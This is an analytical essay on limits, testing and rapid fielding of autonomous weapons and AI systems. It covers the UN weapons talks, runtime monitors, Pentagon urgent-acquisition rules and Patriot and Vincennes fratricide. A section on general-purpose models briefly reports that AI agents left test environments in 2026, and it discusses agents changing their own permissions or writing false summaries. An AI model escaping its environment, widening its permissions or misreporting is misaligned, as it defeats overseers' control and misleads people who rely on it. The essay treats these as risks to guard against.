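The ICRC wants systems tested in realistic and varied conditions even when their use is limited, and it wants their target-identification functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. A small patrol area reduces the number of people a poor classifier might harm, but the people inside it are still entitled to protection.

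Governments have discussed such limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* shows that the convention's expert group called in 2023 for limits on target types, duration and the scope of operations. The group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) added a limit on the number of engagements and a defined perimeter. Under the draft, people should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to disable itself. The weapon should also be unable to change its mission limits significantly, including by learning during use, without human intervention. The ICRC complained that a later draft dropped the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature.

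The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At the preparatory meeting that followed, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no need for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

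Even the agreed text can be read in different ways. On the day it was adopted, Turkey said that it permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, the protection depends on how narrow those parameters are. The group's chairman had also explained that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is still autonomous if an operator names only a category of targets and the weapon determines which objects belong to it.

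The convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) adds that the experts have two years and may recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

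The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Its statement, quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), also said that AI systems could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The United States argues against a ban partly on grounds of accuracy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US paper, which argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more precisely and with less danger to civilians. That may be true of a particular weapon in conditions where it has been tested, and limits on use are one way to keep it in those conditions. The disagreement in Geneva was mostly about whether such limits should bind governments. For now, each government can set its own limits and decide when to make exceptions.

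### Building the limit into the machine

A limit in an order works only if people follow it. Runtime assurance builds the limit into the machine. A simple, checked monitor overrides an unverified controller when the machine nears a safety limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, Simplex, in the 1990s. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. When measurements such as speed and position meet a switching condition, the monitor hands control to a simple backup designed only to keep the machine safe.

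Engineers have to set the monitor to switch while the backup can still succeed, whatever the advanced controller does in the meantime. If the monitor switches only when the machine reaches the limit, the backup will be too late.

Imagine a robotic vehicle driving straight towards a fence that it must not cross, at 10 metres per second. The monitor checks its position every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.5 seconds to respond. Up to 0.6 seconds can therefore pass between the moment the vehicle reaches the switching point and the moment it begins to slow down. The brakes then reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. For speed v, delay t and braking rate a, the stopping distance is:

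d = vt + v²/(2a)

This gives 6 + 10 = 16 metres, which is too short because the unverified controller might accelerate during the delay. If the engine can add 2 metres per second every second, the vehicle could travel 6.4 metres and reach 11.2 metres per second before the brakes respond. It would then need another 12.5 metres to stop. With one metre added for error in the measured position, the monitor must switch when about 20 metres remain.

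Engineers can now prove that the vehicle will not cross the fence, even if its controller is a neural network that nobody understands. They need to know the engine's maximum acceleration, the brakes' weakest braking force, the longest delay and the largest position error. They also need to show that the monitor and brakes work, and that the vehicle starts far enough from the fence. This is much easier than establishing what the network will do in every situation.

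The result is only as accurate as those figures. The table shows the switching distance at three speeds, on dry ground and on wet ground that halves the braking rate.

| Speed (metres per second) | Switching distance, dry (metres) | Switching distance, wet (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 20 | 58 | 103 |

If it rains and the monitor still uses the dry figures, a vehicle at 10 metres per second could run more than 12 metres past the fence, even though the monitor worked exactly as its engineers had proved it would. The engineers could use the wet figures all year, but in dry weather the vehicle would then brake too early and could use less of the ground near the fence.

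### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses this method to stop aircraft from flying into the ground. In 2014 it began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

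The designers made the automatic recovery system act later than an alert pilot normally would. An earlier recovery would leave more room for error, but pilots who fly low on purpose would have a reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. Auto GCAS began to pull up below 9,000 feet, at about 650 knots, and the pilot survived. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Counting each case requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but flight recordings make that judgement much easier to check than the Army's early claims for Patriot.

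This is strong evidence for runtime assurance in favourable conditions. The ground does not move, and engineers understand well how an F-16 flies. The "unverified controller" is also a trained pilot, who may never need rescuing. A worse controller would trigger the safeguard more often. If the backup failed once in every 1,000 uses, daily use would lead to a failure in less than three years on average. The record also covers only collisions with the ground. A terrain map cannot warn of a collision with another aircraft, and Auto GCAS does not check whether a pilot has chosen the right target.

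### When limits hold

Auto GCAS can measure how close the aircraft is to the ground, and it has a manoeuvre that is nearly always safe. Keeping the aircraft above the ground also prevents all the harm the system is meant to prevent. Many weapons lack at least one of these advantages.

Time and shots fired are easy to measure, so a clock or a counter can enforce limits on them, but software cannot simply count the civilians in a village. The people in charge of a weapon must also know what its limits are, and nobody had told the Patriot crew at Dhahran the limit for their system.

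There may also be no safe fallback. A patrolling drone can often abandon its mission and fly away from people, but if a ship's Phalanx gun stops firing at a real missile, the missile may hit the ship. The crew must weigh the danger from the gun against the danger from the attack, and no monitor can remove both.

A system can also spread beyond the area where it was supposed to act. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, spread to roughly 100,000 computers. It did little physical damage elsewhere because it checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before attacking. A force that had relied only on the malware staying at the site would have learned that this limit had failed after the malware had already spread.

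### How limits fail

Conditions can change without anyone noticing, as they do for the vehicle in the rain. The monitoring that Directive 3000.09 requires helps only if someone has decided which changes to look for. A commander who tracks the weather may still overlook a new civilian bus route.

The mechanism that enforces a limit can also perform worse than its designers claimed. Many American scatterable mines are designed to destroy themselves after a set time, and the Pentagon put their failure rate at about one in 10,000. US forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so roughly 12 should have failed. GAO reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found almost 2,000 of these mines unexploded in one of seven sectors of Kuwait. A time limit needs its own evidence from the field, even when the mechanism that enforces it is much simpler than an AI system.

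An enemy may try to push a system across its boundary. In 2012, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to take control of a small helicopter drone. A drone that enforces its patrol area by GPS alone could leave that area while its software showed it inside. An enemy can attack a limit on target types in the same way, using decoys that produce the sensor readings of a lawful target. Designers can make the system compare independent measurements, such as those from GPS and an inertial sensor, but it then needs a rule for when they conflict.

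Commanders may also widen the limits, because a narrow patrol area can leave the next valley undefended and months without an accident can make a wider area look safe. But that record comes from inside the old boundary and may be of little use in predicting how the system will behave beyond it. The Pentagon can waive the new senior review that such a change might require, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a law for fiscal 2026 requires it to notify Congress of any waiver. The notification requirement does not give lawmakers the power to block a waiver.

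### What would the boundary be for a general-purpose model?

A frontier model has no physical stopping distance, so its operating limits would have to specify which tools it may use, which data it may read or change, who may give it instructions, and which tasks it may perform. Ordinary software can mostly check the first three. For example, it can block a connection to an unapproved computer or stop a model from editing a file without determining why the model tried.

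Tasks are harder to restrict, because the same words or tools can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Suppose an air force lets a model summarise maintenance records. The model can read one database, has no internet access, and answers only named engineers. These limits could prevent it from altering the records or sending them to an outsider, but not from writing a false summary. An authorised engineer who trusted that summary might clear an unsafe aircraft to fly, so the model could still contribute to harm outside the system it was confined to.

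Limiting how fast an agent can act can limit the damage it does before someone intervenes. If an agent may spend no more than $500 an hour on spare parts, and an auditor will notice a problem within two hours, the agent can waste at most $1,000 by then. A hundred copies with the same allowance could waste $100,000, unless they share one cap. These losses are easy to calculate because they are measured in money. It is harder to calculate how much damage a misleading intelligence report could do in two hours.

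Whether a system can be stopped safely also depends on its task. Interrupting a model that is drafting text does little harm. An agent that stops halfway through changing a communications network may leave it unusable, so the operator needs a tested way to restore the old settings. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions, much as the UN draft would stop a weapon from changing its own mission limits. Developers also have to test whether the agent can get past its limits, since AI agents left their test environments in several incidents in 2026.

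*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found no basis for broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. Narrower claims, such as that an agent will stay within a bounded mission or obey constraints that software can enforce, may be supportable once the methods mature. Even these are difficult to support because an agent may choose its own sources and tools, or bring in other agents, after testing ends.

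An agent that remembers earlier work can also change without a software update, so its test results may go out of date. Richard and colleagues propose that evidence expire under defined conditions and that a named person or body be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A commander could set a date after which an agent with a growing memory loses its permissions unless testers have examined it again.

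## What happens when urgent need overrides normal testing?

Commanders at war may want new equipment before testing is finished, whatever limits they set on its use. The American armed forces' urgent need process fields equipment for current operations faster than normal buying and testing allow. It expanded during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where troops faced roadside bombs and other fast-changing threats. The Pentagon reported spending at least $76.9 billion on urgent needs between fiscal years 2005 and 2010.

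### Who can declare an urgent need

Most of the rules for urgent acquisition are in a Pentagon instruction that the Air Force reprints, with its own additions, as *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (Department of the Air Force, 2025). A companion directive, *Rapid Fulfillment of Combatant Commander Urgent Operational Needs* (DoD, 2022), determines who may submit a request. When a need affects more than one service, the regional or functional commander submits it and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff validates it. The chairman should consider what would happen to the mission and the troops if the need went unmet. Each service can also validate its own needs.

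The deputy secretary of defense chairs a group that can declare other problems urgent. The secretary or deputy secretary can also use a special authority to waive some laws and regulations or spend money that Congress provided for something else.

Equipment bought through the urgent route must be ready to field within two years. A programme may spend up to $525 million on development and testing and $3.065 billion on purchases, in 2020 dollars. The equipment should use proven technology and need little development, although the official in charge can grant exceptions. A programme does not qualify if the normal budget process could deliver in an acceptable time. If a complete solution would take too long, the services should field a partial one while they work on the rest.

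### Which tests remain

A normal programme has a master plan for all its testing, but an urgent one usually needs only a short plan listing the schedule, kinds of test, conditions and equipment required. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, monitors every urgent programme and selects some for closer oversight. For those, it approves the operational test plans and must agree that the equipment is ready. The military services approve the plans for the others, and these plans may include a quick operational assessment before fielding.

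Engineers must still assess performance and safety, but troops may receive the equipment with known faults, including safety faults. The official in charge consults the users and decides which faults to fix and which risks to accept. Troops then develop tactics to reduce the accepted risks. Safety engineers normally treat procedures like these as a last resort.

The service must also tell troops about known hazards and accepted risks, which is the kind of information the Patriot crew at Dhahran lacked.

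After fielding, the programme manager arranges an assessment of the equipment in use, preferably by operational testers in the field. Within a year, another official reviews its performance, its accident record and the long-term need for it. The service can then dispose of it, keep it for the current conflict or turn it into a permanent programme. Officials must renew a decision to keep it for the conflict at least every two years, but the instruction does not limit the number of renewals. Equipment could therefore stay in use for years without the full testing that a permanent programme would normally receive.

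### What the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan showed

The process usually met its deadline. GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) examined 30 projects with usable schedule data and found that 26 had reached troops within two years or expected to. The 21 already in the field had taken a median of 13 months, although more than half of the 30 had fallen behind their own schedules. One of the fastest, a tow truck for recovering damaged mine-resistant vehicles, arrived within six months. Its managers already worked with the companies that built those vehicles, and senior officials supported the project.

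These figures measure how soon the first units received equipment, not whether it worked. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) found that the Pentagon could not measure how effective its urgent solutions were. The Pentagon's records were so incomplete that GAO conducted 23 case studies of its own. Joint commanders had no formal way to learn how equipment performed after delivery, and one solution stayed in the field for 18 months without meeting the troops' needs.

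The organisation set up to defeat roadside bombs received nearly $16 billion through fiscal year 2009. GAO found that the organisation did not know about all the counter-bomb projects under way across the Pentagon and had difficulty handing its own projects over to the services. In the 2012 sample, it also took longer than other sponsors to reach a contract. These criticisms concern its management and do not show what share of its devices failed.

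Duplication made the results harder to follow. In 2011, GAO counted at least 31 bodies that managed urgent needs. According to Defense Daily, GAO also found that the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps had each paid for their own systems for similar jamming work. The 2022 directive addresses part of the feedback problem by requiring a procedure for commanders to judge whether rapidly fielded equipment is good enough.

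In 2010, GAO found that lack of funding was the biggest cause of delay in 11 of the 23 cases. It also blamed immature technology and poor training in how to write and process requests, but did not name testing among the main causes. Two years later, it found that off-the-shelf products took longer than other solutions to identify, fund and put under contract, but arrived quickly after that. Programmes moved faster when they used existing contracts or skipped competition. The Pentagon could therefore have saved a lot of time without reducing testing any further. But these programmes already used shortened tests, so we cannot tell from the audits how much time full testing would have added.

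### When is a test worth the wait?

The usual argument for speed is that an imperfect solution now is worth more than a better one later. In *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University (DAU) prefers an 80% solution in seven or eight weeks to a 95% solution in two years. Suppose the percentages are the share of attacks each device stops, and attacks come at a steady rate. The later device would need almost 12 years from the start of development to match the total number of attacks stopped by the earlier one. A force could also replace the earlier device when the better one arrived.

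This reasoning assumes that somebody knows the quick solution is 80% effective. It also assumes that a failure leaves troops no worse off than before. But a faulty device could do harm, for example by disrupting friendly radios or leading a patrol to take a road it would otherwise avoid.

A hypothetical device will save two lives a week if it works, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a hidden defect. If it does, it will cause five deaths a week until someone notices and withdraws it. A four-week test would certainly reveal the defect. But while troops waited for the result, the expected number of deaths that the device could have prevented is about seven, because there is a 90% chance that it works.

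| Time to notice the defect in the field | Expected deaths from skipping the test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 | Field at once |
| 14 weeks | 7 | About equal |
| 18 months | 39 | Test first |

The device is equally likely to be defective in every row, but the right choice changes because some forces would notice the defect sooner than others. A force can reasonably test less before fielding if its reporting is fast and honest, but not if it takes 18 months to notice a failure. GAO's 2010 findings suggest that the Pentagon was then using the faster process without the feedback needed to justify it.

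### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to field equipment that detects or stops drones faster. The Pentagon published it on 2 October. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a five-page order meant to speed up approvals for equipment that protects bases and other sites in the United States. The order requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk.

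The urgent need instruction already requires programme managers to consider the danger to a commander if equipment does not arrive in time. The memorandum gives that danger more weight and pressures reviewers who might cause a delay.

The Pentagon's release, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lists the main changes. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reviewers must use relevant test data and approvals from elsewhere. When testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk, they are to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need.

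A reviewer who rejects a request must now sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If a reviewer does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo on 5 November. In it, he tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

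The task force's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, defended the policy as a way to remove barriers to lawful, safe and effective operations. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases, and some incidents reportedly involved coordinated swarms. Repeating an identical safety review produces little new evidence, and GAO found duplication in 2011, so the services could save time by sharing results without lowering the standard. The Pentagon also says the memorandum does not authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or the troops.

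Evidence from earlier tests may not apply in a new place. A jammer that passed its tests on a remote range could interfere with other radio users near a town, and a gun that is safe at sea could drop stray rounds on houses. The rule on repeated reviews says a new use or a material change can justify another review. But someone must still decide what counts as material, and that person now has 30 days and a strong incentive to approve.

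The paperwork also favors approval. A reviewer who refuses must write a justification that senior officials will see, while the release describes no equivalent for a reviewer who approves. Ordinary risk acceptance rules still require a signature for a known hazard, but they do not help much when nobody has looked for the hazard. If approvals and refusals both needed a short written reason, senior officials could later compare mistaken approvals with mistaken refusals.

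Interim approvals are also dangerous because, without a time limit that forces somebody to look again, they could last until someone remembers to replace them. The urgent need instruction is firmer, since it requires a review within a year.

### From exception to rule

The Pentagon has begun to handle its other purchases the way it handles urgent needs. In November 2025, the Department of War announced a plan to turn the whole acquisition system into a "Warfighting Acquisition System" that would speed the fielding of "urgently needed capabilities". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* describes the reforms as putting speed above other requirements. In January 2026, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, a further memorandum from Hegseth, embraced "continuous test and evaluation"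 as part of making the armed forces "AI-first".

One large test before fielding provides little evidence about software that changes every month, so there is a reasonable case for testing it continuously. But continuous testing needs testers, and the Pentagon has cut DOT&E's staff. That office picks out the urgent programmes that need independent scrutiny and approves plans for checking them after deployment. With fewer people and more fast programmes, it will have to leave more of that work to the services that want the equipment.

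The process for deciding what is urgent is also changing. GovWin IQ's *What to Know about the New Defense Acquisition Transformation Strategy* reports that the Pentagon is abolishing the requirements system through which the Joint Staff validates joint urgent needs. The acquisition university still listed the urgent need rules as governing policy in July 2026. To get a need validated, a commander must show that waiting would endanger lives or a mission. If every purchase counts as urgent, officials lose a way to decide which purchases justify shorter testing.

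In 2009, the Defense Science Board's *Fulfillment of Urgent Operational Needs* concluded that a single acquisition process could not meet all the Pentagon's needs. The advisory panel was arguing for a separate fast route, but its conclusion is equally a reason not to use the fast route for everything. A bomb detector for troops already under attack needs a different balance between speed and evidence than a fighter aircraft meant to serve for decades.

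AI programmes face an additional problem because the fast route for software was not designed around them. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software pathway and compared it with a conventional software programme. The rules consistently supported cybersecurity and modular design, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing how a model was built, deciding when to retrain it and noticing when its performance declines. Other guidance covers some of these matters, but programme offices have to find and interpret it themselves.

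This study examined documents, so it does not show how often real programmes miss a problem, and an experienced team might fill the gaps. It does show where rapid fielding of AI is vulnerable. The rules are least specific about what to watch for after a system is fielded, which a force needs to know when it has tested less beforehand.

### Project Agincourt and the lesson of Ukraine

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to supply drones and robots across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to build the command.

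Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter on 19 October that they want robotics companies to work directly with military units, and regional commanders to choose different mixes of systems for different wars. MeriTalk quotes their rule for deciding what to buy in quantity: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They also promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper". The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

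Much of this addresses a weakness in traditional testing. Testing missiles with ordinary troops in demanding exercises would have exposed more of the problems that emerged over Vietnam. Cutting systems that perform badly is also cheaper than defending them for years.

Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times, even though most of the small piloted ones seem to miss. RUSI estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80% of them failed to reach their targets, so Ukraine had to launch between two and a half and five for each one that succeeded. A crewed aircraft that failed this often would be useless, but a cheap drone can still be worth buying because when it fails, the user usually loses one drone and no pilot.

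That tolerance does not extend to every autonomous system. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle does harm, unlike one that loses its signal and falls in a field. An overall failure rate counts both the same way, and a competition that rewarded hits alone could favour a system that also made more mistaken attacks.

How well a weapon works is also hard to measure in combat, as the Army's early claims for Patriot showed. To learn from combat, Project Agincourt would need independent scoring, data recorders on its weapons and a report of every launch. Its evidence would also come late for a war unlike the current ones, because an exercise in the Pacific can only imitate an enemy's jamming.

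Letting each region choose its own mix of systems leaves fewer trials for each one, so testers can show less about how reliable it is. If they ran 3,000 independent trials of one system without a dangerous failure, they could conclude with 95% confidence, using the 3/n rule, that its dangerous failure rate was below 0.1%. If they divided the same trials equally among ten different systems, they could conclude only that each system's rate was below 1%. Commanders may still be right to want variety, because an enemy trick that defeats one design may not defeat the others.

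Congress may also have less influence than usual. A new combatant command with its own buying powers needs legislation, and the project's leaders plan to consult lawmakers by the end of December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that they also noted that the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. The project's leaders aim for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

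### When speed pays

Rapid fielding is easiest to justify when waiting causes a known harm, the first batch is small, users report failures quickly and truthfully, each failure stays local, and full testing has a deadline. The three American approaches meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Urgent need process | Counter-drone memorandum | Project Agincourt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm from waiting | Someone must validate the need | Drones already fly over bases | Partly: it also prepares for future wars |
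| Small first batch | An official sets the initial quantity | No limit in the Pentagon's release | Results decide what grows |
| Quick, truthful feedback | Required now, but missing from the joint process in 2010 | The task force collects data and refusals | Relies on exercises and combat |
| Local failures | Depends on the equipment | Doubtful near homes or airports | Likely for a lost drone, not for a mistaken attack |
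| Deadline for full testing | Review within a year, but full testing is not guaranteed | Only where an approval has a time limit | None in the October letter |

The conditions can partly compensate for one another. A small batch limits the damage when feedback is slow, and quick feedback makes a larger batch less dangerous. A serious present harm can justify taking more risk, but it doesn't make the equipment more likely to work. Deadlines matter most once a system is popular, because troops who depend on it will resist giving it up for tests and its makers will have little reason to push for testing.

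### Staged releases of AI models

AI developers can first release a model to a small group of users and widen access as evidence accumulates. This resembles fielding a small first batch, and the same conditions help show when it reduces risk. The harm from waiting is clearest for a narrow use, such as a model that finds software flaws criminals are already exploiting. A rival's expected release does not make waiting harmful in the same way. For a general-purpose model, the harm may be real but spread across many uses, and some of it will be the developer's own lost revenue.

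The number of customers is a poor measure of batch size, because one company can run thousands of agents. A cap on actions or permissions would limit the damage more reliably. Developers can collect feedback faster than an army can, since their computers can record each request, but they can't tell from a log whether a plausible answer was wrong. Early users are also likely to be cooperative, so a trouble-free first stage is weak evidence that the model will resist attackers after general release.

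A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw access when something goes wrong, but it cannot recall published weights or undo everything an agent has already done on someone else's network. Publishing weights or letting an agent act on outside networks therefore requires stronger evidence than a limited trial behind the developer's own controls. Each stage should also have a fixed deadline, and access should return to the previous level if the developer has not completed the promised tests by then.

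## What changed after air defences shot down the wrong aircraft?

Deploying a system early makes more sense if its users learn quickly from its failures. Air defence is a good public test of how well armed forces learn, because they cannot easily overlook the loss of an airliner or one of their own fighters. In four episodes between 1988 and 2024, crews using the Aegis, Patriot and Tor systems shot down two airliners and three friendly military aircraft. Inquiries followed each time, and most led to repairs or retraining, but some of the same problems returned.

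### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and Iranian fighters used. The ship's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

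Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American military's investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the ship's recorded data. The Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed and transmitted a civilian code. But crew in the combat information centre had reported that it was descending, and one had reported a code that they associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought this operator might have picked up a military aircraft on the ground because he had left his IFF equipment set on the airport. He attributed much of the remaining error to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack interpret new information to fit it.

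The displays had made the mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive figures on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's inquiry led to recommendations for better displays, and the Navy funded a long research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers trained teams to catch one another's errors and built a prototype display that showed the evidence for and against a hostile identification. Experienced officers generally did better with it in laboratory exercises, but nobody knows how many mistaken shots the research prevented at sea.

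The Pentagon punished nobody, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

The Army seems to have learned little from the Navy's *Vincennes* disaster. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reviewed about 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot. He found no mention of the *Vincennes*, although specialists had discussed the case widely and Patriot had much in common with the ship's system.

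### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot entered service in 1984 with two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that a contractor's engineer told him the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that is often full of friendly aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

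Ballistic missiles then changed how crews worked, because the missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, and the Army emerged from the war more confident in Patriot than the evidence justified. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army later shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews.

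### Two shootdowns in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards the battery. The object was a British Tornado descending to its base. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

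The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which found no single decisive cause. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered missile types from all over the world. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit warnings did not show. The equipment had passed a ground check, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight.

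The battery should have had other ways to recognise the aircraft. It could have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. Its main communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery therefore depended on a single source of identification, which failed.

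The crew had followed their rules and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but if Hawley's is the relevant one, an instruction to wait would have helped little.

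Commanders then wanted a way to double-check targets before Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Less than two weeks after the loss of the Tornado, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on Patriot's displays. The officer directing a battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor used its own seeker to home in on a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

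The improvised safeguard meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

### How a tiny error rate still kills people

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

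The Army counted two friendly aircraft among 11 American engagements, an error rate of 18%. This rate describes how far a crew could trust an engagement once Patriot had begun it. Measured against all coalition flights, the rate was two in 41,000, or about one in 20,500, which describes the risk to a pilot on one flight.

The difference arises because real missiles are rare. In the table's hypothetical cases, Patriot identifies all nine missiles, and the only thing that varies is how often it misidentifies a friendly flight as a missile.

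| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Expected mistakes in 41,000 flights | Share of all missile alarms that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% |

Even a system that correctly recognised 99.99% of friendly flights would be wrong in almost a third of its alarms. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, only about one alarm in 450 would have been for a friendly aircraft, at the error rate actually observed. Automatic fire could therefore be reckless in the real war but sensible in one with many more enemy missiles, even with the same software.

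One flight could also pass several batteries. If each of about 60 batteries had observed every flight once, they would have made nearly 2.5 million observations, and two shootdowns would mean one fatal mistake per 1.2 million observations or so. Testers could hardly have measured such a low rate in advance. Even the wartime record leaves the rate per flight uncertain, because two shootdowns are compatible with anything from about one in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700.

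A missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy for the same reason. If the equipment had failed on 1% of coalition flights, about 410 friendly flights would not have replied, compared with nine enemy missiles. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a crew that gets no reply needs some other way to identify the aircraft.

The arithmetic applies to any alarm for a rare event, including software that scans conversations with an AI model for signs of an attack.

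### What the Army knew and what it changed

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft could not reliably combine their information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky where, by the board's figure, friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to one. The board recommended repairing IFF, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

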